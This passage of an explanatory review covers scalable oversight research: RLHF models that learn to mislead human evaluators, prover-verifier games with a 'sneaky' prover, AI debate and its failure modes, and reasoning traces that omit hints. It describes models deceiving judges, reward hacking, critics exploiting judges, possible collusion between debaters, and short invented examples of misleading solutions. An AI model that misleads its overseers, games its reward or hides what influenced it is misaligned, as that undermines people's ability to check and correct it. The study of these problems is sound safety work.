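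Human evaluators then judged answers from each model before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and Wen and colleagues had screened out people who checked carelessly or simply agreed with the model.

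| | Reading, reward from earlier judges | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

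The models barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, for example, about half of the answers were right both before and after training. Evaluators still approved more answers, and the first two rows show roughly which ones. Each extra approval adds a wrong judgment if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. For programs, approval and wrong judgments both rose by about 14 points, so out of every 100 programs, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. For reading, with the reward from earlier judges, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

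Training models for approval therefore made people both more willing to accept answers and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward came from earlier judges, people did worse than chance.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model than with the untrained one. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes when reading answers from either version and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

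### How the wrong answers became harder to catch

Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. An argument might support one answer at first and the other by the end, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their evidence looked relevant even when the model had made it up or chosen it selectively. Training for approval seems to remove contradictions, the clue that readers in Si and colleagues' experiment relied on most when they had only an explanation.

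Similarly, the wrong programs written after training contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and their structure was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. For one puzzle, training made the program worse but its faults harder for a person to find. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

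Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A method that detects flaws trained in on purpose may therefore miss errors that training produces by accident.

### Flaws in the training

It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF has these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage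 at all, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right, and the reading model had little to learn except how to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the original result also depended on the older model or its instructions.

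However, they did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the corrected version had become more convincing. This matters to an overseer as much as the improvement in accuracy.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is a fair defence of giving the reward model too little information, but a weaker defence of withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues add that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither restriction. They accept that training on feedback can encourage models to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that this experiment doesn't show how often the usual training with paid evaluators has that effect.

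The programming result has fewer known problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part, but the central mechanism doesn't depend on the missing text. The reward came from two easy tests, people also check programs with a few easy tests, and the model learned to pass such tests without solving the puzzle. However, only ten people evaluated the programs, and the increase in their mistakes was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

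### A better reward or more time

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers, which removes the incentive to mislead. These models gave more right answers, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the approval rewards. In the reading task, though, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded the model for choosing the right answer but not for explaining it clearly.

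The time limits probably also contributed to the result. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words, so someone with three minutes could only search the passage for relevant parts. Even before training, evaluators got more than 40% of their reading judgments wrong. With an hour, many of them would presumably have noticed invented evidence, but the experiment included no group with more time. Short limits are realistic for some training data, since the people who rate chatbot answers often spend very little time on each. They are less realistic for an auditor examining a few important answers.

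### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on maths problems that a schoolchild might solve in a few steps, rewarding it only for correctness. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model had written before this training. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking is most useful.

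Their remedy was a kind of game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that scores them. The prover has two roles, and its instructions tell it which one to play. The helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. The "sneaky" prover earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

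1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their starting state, and begin again.

With each round, the verifier learns from more of the sneaky prover's tricks, and earlier tricks tend to stop working. The helpful prover has to write solutions that this verifier will still accept. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a solution a weak model could check in this way would also be easier for a person to check.

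Kirchner and colleagues aimed for two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. They prove that an ideal version of the game leads to both, but real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions. The evidence here therefore comes from testing how long it takes to fool the verifier, rather than from formal guarantees like those that exist for some mathematical proofs. Fooling the verifier generally took longer after more rounds of the game.

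The method works only if the verifier is neither too small nor too large relative to the prover. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read.

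### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to 75 human raters, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. About half of the solutions were right. After dropping four raters who did no better than chance, they had almost 16,000 judgments.

Over the rounds of training, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions from the model before training, although the trained model was much better at maths. The game therefore improved the model's accuracy while keeping its solutions about as clear as they were before, and it avoided the unreadable text that came from rewarding correctness alone.

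Unlike the high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the raters could have solved most of these problems themselves with a little more time. Because every rater saw a full solution, the study doesn't show how well they would have judged the answer without one.

The wrong solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only an earlier pilot tested deliberately misleading solutions, giving ten raters a minute for each one. The raters caught most of the sneaky prover's errors at first, but fewer in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because the raters saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. If the result is right, the training that makes a helpful model easier to check also produces a model whose errors people are more likely to miss.

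The sneaky prover's errors became small in its later solutions. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, and a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly, then gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The division is the only error. But the small verifier was not always a good stand-in for a person, since it also gave a high score to a solution from the same round that claimed November has 11 days.

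Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version, similar to training for approval, that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. In early rounds, the prover learned to score highly with solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but raters in the pilot did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The clearer solutions seem to have come from rewarding correctness and convincingness together, not merely from using a verifier.

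The method's main limit is that someone has to know the right answers to the training problems, which is easy for school maths and much harder for medical advice or a hotel recommendation. Without an answer key, human approval may be the only reward available, though another proposal is to train two systems to argue opposite sides before a judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that clear writing learned on problems with known answers might carry over to other subjects, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

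### The legibility tax

The model trained to write checkable solutions got fewer problems right than the one trained only to be correct, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a loss of about 20 percentage points, with accuracy of 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. That is too large for many uses, since people would have to catch a great many errors to make up for it.

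Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from using the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. A language model uses its written steps to work out the answer, and requiring those steps to be easy to read may interfere with that. The researchers proposed having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee tried this by first training a "solver" only to get the right answer. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution, without changing the answer, so that a smaller verifier could check it. As in the original game, they also trained the model to play a sneaky role, writing convincing solutions with wrong answers.

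On a test set of 1,024 school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the solver with the translator got 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared. A single prover that Kim and Lee trained by a method similar to the original one got only 22.3%. These models were much smaller than OpenAI's, which helps explain the lower scores. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the single prover could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

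Kim and Lee report that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, and that the verifier became harder to fool between the two rounds of training. No people judged the rewritten solutions, so these findings don't show that a person could tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

A human test would be especially useful here because the translator writes a post-hoc explanation even when the solver is wrong, which happens on 43% of the problems. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when it keeps the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, but it could keep the answer while replacing the reasoning behind it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one-sided post-hoc explanations had the highest false acceptance rate.

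The reward only partly guards against this. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses points for a version that the verifier finds more convincing than average. But it loses more for one that is no more convincing than average, so the reward does not encourage it to make the solver's mistake obvious. A verifier or a person might still learn to reject such solutions, but Kim and Lee tested only the verifier.

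### The same mistake written two ways

A small invented example shows how the two kinds of reward could lead to different explanations of the same wrong answer. A coat costs €150. A shop takes 20% off, then takes 10% off the reduced price. The customer should pay €108, but suppose a model takes both discounts from the original price. A solution written for approval might read:

> The two discounts add up to a generous 30%. Since 30% of €150 is €45, the customer pays only €105. To double-check, €105 + €45 = €150, which is exactly the original price.

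A solution written to be checked might read:

> 1. The first discount is 20% of €150, which is €30.
> 2. This leaves a price of €120.
> 3. The second discount is 10% of €150, which is €15.
> 4. The customer pays €120 − €15 = €105.

In the version written for approval, the mistake is hidden in the first sentence, which sounds like simple addition. The double-check is reassuring but useless, because it would work for any discount. It is like the tests that the wrong programs passed. In the numbered version, a reader can compare the third step with the question and see that the second discount should be 10% of €120.

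But a clear layout helps readers find a mistake only if the mistake is visible in the written steps. A sneaky prover could keep the same four lines and write in the third that 10% of €120 is €15. That line now matches the question, and the final subtraction is still right. To find the error, the reader has to redo the multiplication, which takes a few seconds here but could take hours in a long calculation.

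## Two AI systems arguing opposite sides before a judge

In the last version of the coat problem, a second AI system could have pointed the reader to the line with the wrong multiplication. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

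The proposal is based on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Someone who defends a false answer usually has to support it with more false claims, and an opponent can attack the weakest one. The dispute should then narrow to something the judge can check, such as a single multiplication. If the premise holds, the best way to win is to argue for the right answer. Yampolskiy doubted that people could judge between competing AI explanations, but in a debate each system at least has an opponent with a reason to expose its lies.

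Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. This comparison shows what an opponent adds to a one-sided explanation. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. The consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time.

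Early experiments with human judges had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a long story that the judge hadn't read. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped such judges. But a debater who quotes a hidden story is partly supplying information the judge is missing, whereas an overseer often has all the documents but lacks the expertise to judge them.

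### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. Participants chose between two opposing statements, followed three rounds of argument, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

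In a debate about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. In the first round, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

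Anyone who remembers Concorde can now reject the false statement. A consultant arguing for that statement would have no reason to mention Concorde, so the reader would have to notice the omission without help. Most readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed omissions, but an opponent can supply the missing information.

The table gives the results for people who judged alone. The counts follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

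| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the exchange | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after it | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then misled | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy (p = 0.028) and consultancy does not, based on comparing each group's final score with its own starting score. The debate group started below chance, so even random second guesses would have moved its score towards 50%. The final scores differ by about 9 points in favour of debate, with a rough 95% interval from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The paper reports no direct test of this difference, although its methods section describes tests of that kind.

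The third and fourth rows are better evidence because they separate people who started right from people who started wrong. The consultant corrected wrong answers about as often as the debaters did. But it also talked 44% of the people who started right out of their answer, compared with 11% in the debate group, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. If both groups had started at 50% correct, then at these rates their final scores would have been about 62% for debate and 49% for consultancy.

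Consultancy also raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Many of the one-sided explanations in earlier experiments had a similar effect.

Two other groups of participants also read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. When these groups are combined with the first, the accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the first group's 16 points, because the combined group started close to chance.

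The design may have favoured debate, however. Carro and colleagues required the debater with the false statement to argue consistently from a broader false belief, such as that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. A subtler lie might have been easier to defend. The consultant had to follow the same rule but faced no opponent who could take advantage of it. The consultancy group also earned less on average, about £11 an hour compared with £17, so its members may have made less effort.

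The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. A specialist could reasonably dispute one statement they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

Debate also failed to correct many misconceptions. Among people who began with the wrong belief about the overall topic, the share who chose the right statement rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance.

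### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They counted each group's answers as votes, giving more weight to more confident judges. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than the weighting, which changed the final score by only two groups out of 72. The researchers also formed the groups after collecting the data, so the members never acted as a jury. Still, giving confident people more weight makes sense here, because after the debates, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

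Discussing a debate with others did not make people more accurate. In groups of two to four people who read a debate and then talked for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### When the judge is an AI

A company that trains a model on millions of answers can't have people judge a debate about each one, so most proposals use a weaker AI system as the judge. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates. The table gives the share of right answers when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

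| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. The larger models already had most of the facts, so debate could add little but could still lead them to abandon a right answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy was about as harmful as debate.

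The smallest models had the more basic problem of favouring whichever argument came first. Llama chose the right statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% when that argument came second, so a judge like this would reward debaters largely for the order of their arguments.

Debate does no better on questions that are hard for the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models initially disagreed. Weaker AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, compared with 62.1% when the strong models could change their positions and worked to find the exact point of disagreement instead.

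However, this alternative relies on the models being honest. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it, so the judge is deferring to the models more than overseeing them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest models would undermine both their procedure and debate.

### Criticism without a full debate

A simpler option is to have one AI system criticise another's answer, without a long exchange. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that such critiques help people find flaws, but that critics also sometimes invent problems.

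Elasky and colleagues tested when a critique helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the judge decided whether each solution was right. In consultancy, the strong model also defended its solution. In debate, a critic running on the same strong model first decided whether it agreed with the solution, then argued for that view. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden document to quote.

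Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. For those three pairs, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. Few of the explanations in earlier experiments improved the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in this way.

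By their account, a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique. Warren and colleagues' participants similarly opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

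The best critiques gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. This is more useful than a list of possible mistakes, which is what one half of a two-sided explanation provides. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

But Elasky and colleagues describe these conditions as a hypothesis, and they derived them from the same five pairs that the conditions are meant to explain. They also tested only AI judges, on problems whose answers a computer can check. A person reading a critique of medical advice may have no way to check it that compares to running a program.

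### Arguments too tangled to refute

A lie may be hard to refute if the opponent can't find the error in the argument for it. Suppose a system claims that a bridge is safe and supports this with a calculation of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may find in its own analysis that the bridge is unsafe but be unable to identify the wrong step. If it has to name one, it will probably pick a correct step and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It is a serious problem for the original premise of debate, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

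Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a remedy. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true, so it no longer has to find a false claim. The prover can then dispute one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the bridge example, the estimator might give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 37%. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the mistake.

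But the same estimates would also cast doubt on a correct calculation of 100 steps. An honest prover would need an argument that still holds if some of the estimates are slightly off, such as one that reaches the conclusion in several independent ways. Some true answers may not have such an argument. The protocol is also theoretical, and its guarantees depend on assumptions that real models and judges may not meet.

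### True evidence that leaves a false impression

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate to influence something other than the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win, so a debater can choose which true claims to make, and how to order and word them, to serve a hidden aim as well.

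For example, two systems might debate for a traveller whether a hotel offers free cancellation. The one arguing that it does could quote a guest who cancelled without paying and also praised the rooms from an earlier stay. The quotation is genuine and the verdict is correct, but the traveller now thinks better of the hotel. The opposing system is rewarded for winning the argument about cancellation, so it has no reason to mention the hotel's bad reviews.

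Holland and colleagues study a mathematical model in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. If the debater shifts its reports slightly in one direction, each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But the shifts can reveal information about an unrelated question, and the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

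Their partial remedy is to check consecutive reports in groups, which makes a persistent bias easier to catch but gives the judge more work. They have not tested any of this on people. Their model measures how much information the reports carry, but someone could read all of it without being influenced.

Another reply is to debate the question the user cares about, such as "Is this the best hotel for this traveller?" The opponent would then have a reason to mention the commission and other hotels' better reviews. A one-sided explanation can omit both, so debate could be a better defence against manipulation. But the opponent would have to know about the commission, and the judge would have to weigh several considerations with no agreed correct answer. Carro and colleagues avoided such questions because they needed a known answer to measure accuracy.

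### Debaters that learn the judge's weaknesses

Training by debate rewards a debater for convincing the judge, just as RLHF rewards a model for answers that human raters approve of. The debater could therefore learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of finding better arguments. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better.

This happened in preliminary experiments that Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a model both to solve competition maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Its solutions became more accurate, and improved more than they did with consultancy training. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. In longer debates, it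 first agreed with a solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and always let the critic speak last. They also caution that their plotted results come from a single random seed and that they spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for consultancy.

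Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, obtained better results with harder maths problems and more capable models. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
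| AI judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward for matching the known answer | 77.3% |

The gain of 2 points from debate is small, though it closes about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The results later in training matter more. Without a critic, the judge gave higher and higher rewards while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to correctness as before. Developers without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need training that doesn't make the model worse if it runs too long.

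When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique offset this. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they did not help when Elasky and colleagues used debate only to judge finished answers.

Two more studies support training or selection by debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained against each other. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* tested only ten programming questions. Picking the solutions that most convinced a judge lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this drop.

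But Kenton and colleagues' success depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with a limit of up to 150 words, the critic wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws, though it also pointed out real mistakes. They worry that the limit may prevent it from explaining a subtle error properly.

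People may be less susceptible to this trick. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, extremely persuasive wording did not increase people's reliance on the AI. But a critic trained against human judges could instead learn to exploit human weaknesses, such as trust in a calm, detailed explanation.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible, and they don't expect it to be honest. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer. In their plan, people design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while an AI judge reads the arguments. This training could make a model's answers more accurate without making its explanations easier for people to check. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether people could check them.

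Debate also works only if both sides try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two systems that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, for example if the critic did not point out the solver's mistakes. They therefore recommend starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do this.

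## Reasoning models that leave out what influenced them

In a debate, one system can attack the other's argument, but it usually can't tell whether that argument is the real reason for the answer. The hotel booking assistant might recommend a hotel because of its commission, then explain that the hotel is cheaper, quieter and closer to the station. If all of that is true, a user who checks it will find that the argument is sound, but won't find out that the assistant chose the hotel for the commission.

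To measure whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what caused the answer, so they often add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The bias changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) later applied the test to reasoning models.

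### One question with and without a hint

Young used six kinds of hint modelled on those of Chen and colleagues, each pointing to a wrong option. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, the researcher counts the answer as influenced. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge decides whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

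Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, and the options are (A) nitrogen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) argon and (D) oxygen. Without a hint, the model correctly answers B. When the prompt includes the sentence "A Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is C", it answers C. In its trace, it argues that Mars is too small to hold on to light gases, and that argon is heavy and doesn't react with rock, so it would have built up over time.

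This trace counts as unfaithful because the model switched to argon only after seeing the professor's opinion and left that opinion out of the trace. A reader who knows that carbon dioxide is heavier than argon could reject the argument, but still wouldn't learn where the answer came from. If the model had written, "The professor is an expert, so I'll choose C," the trace would have been faithful, but the answer would still have been wrong.

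### How often models mentioned the hint

Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers the hint influenced, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

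| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

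(The sixth hint only moved the target option to first place, so it added no text to acknowledge.)

R1's faithfulness rate in this test was 75%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests the difference comes from more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A model's faithfulness rate therefore depends on the kind of hint and on who or what judges the answers.

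The definition matters most for the professor hint. The rates in the table come from a judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a classifier that accepted certain key phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and it gave a rate of 97% instead of 54%. The model apparently often mentioned the professor but presented its choice as the result of its own analysis. That misrepresents the cause, but an overseer who read the trace would at least know that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

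Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because Young asked each question only once in each form. When Young only reordered the options, 186 answers switched to the target. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, and none of those traces counted as acknowledging it, the true acknowledgment rate would be about 50%.

In a rough keyword count, about 88% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are much shorter than traces and omit most of their content. Someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

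Training models to get more answers right does not solve the problem. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found such training made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. If the reward depends only on the final answer, explaining how the model reached it does not raise the reward.

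### Whether incomplete reasoning is still useful

An overseer may not need a complete account of what caused an answer. Young summarises an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning traces can be very informative about unsafe behaviour even if they don't exactly match the model's internal computation. For example, a trace that doesn't mention the influence of a professor's opinion might still reveal a plan to delete a user's files.

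Hint tests may also understate how informative traces are on harder tasks. A hint gives away the answer, so a model can use it without working anything out in writing. If a task has too many steps for a model to complete silently, the model has to write some of them down, and an overseer can read them. An assistant that had to find the combination of hotels, flights and insurance that earned its owner the most commission would probably need to write out the commission figures to compare them.

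However, manipulation often takes very little reasoning. A model needs no calculation to prefer the better-paying of two hotels. Models also write reasoning that they don't need. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that probed models' internal activity and found that they sometimes settled on an answer early and kept reasoning in writing. Models may also be able to do more reasoning silently as they improve. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

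### Turning internal activity into English

Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can try to read its internal activity. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for translating these numbers into English:

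1. Researchers run the model on a text and record the activation at one token, usually from a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

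The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of the thoughts in the descriptions may therefore reflect Opus 4.5's idea of how a language model thinks.

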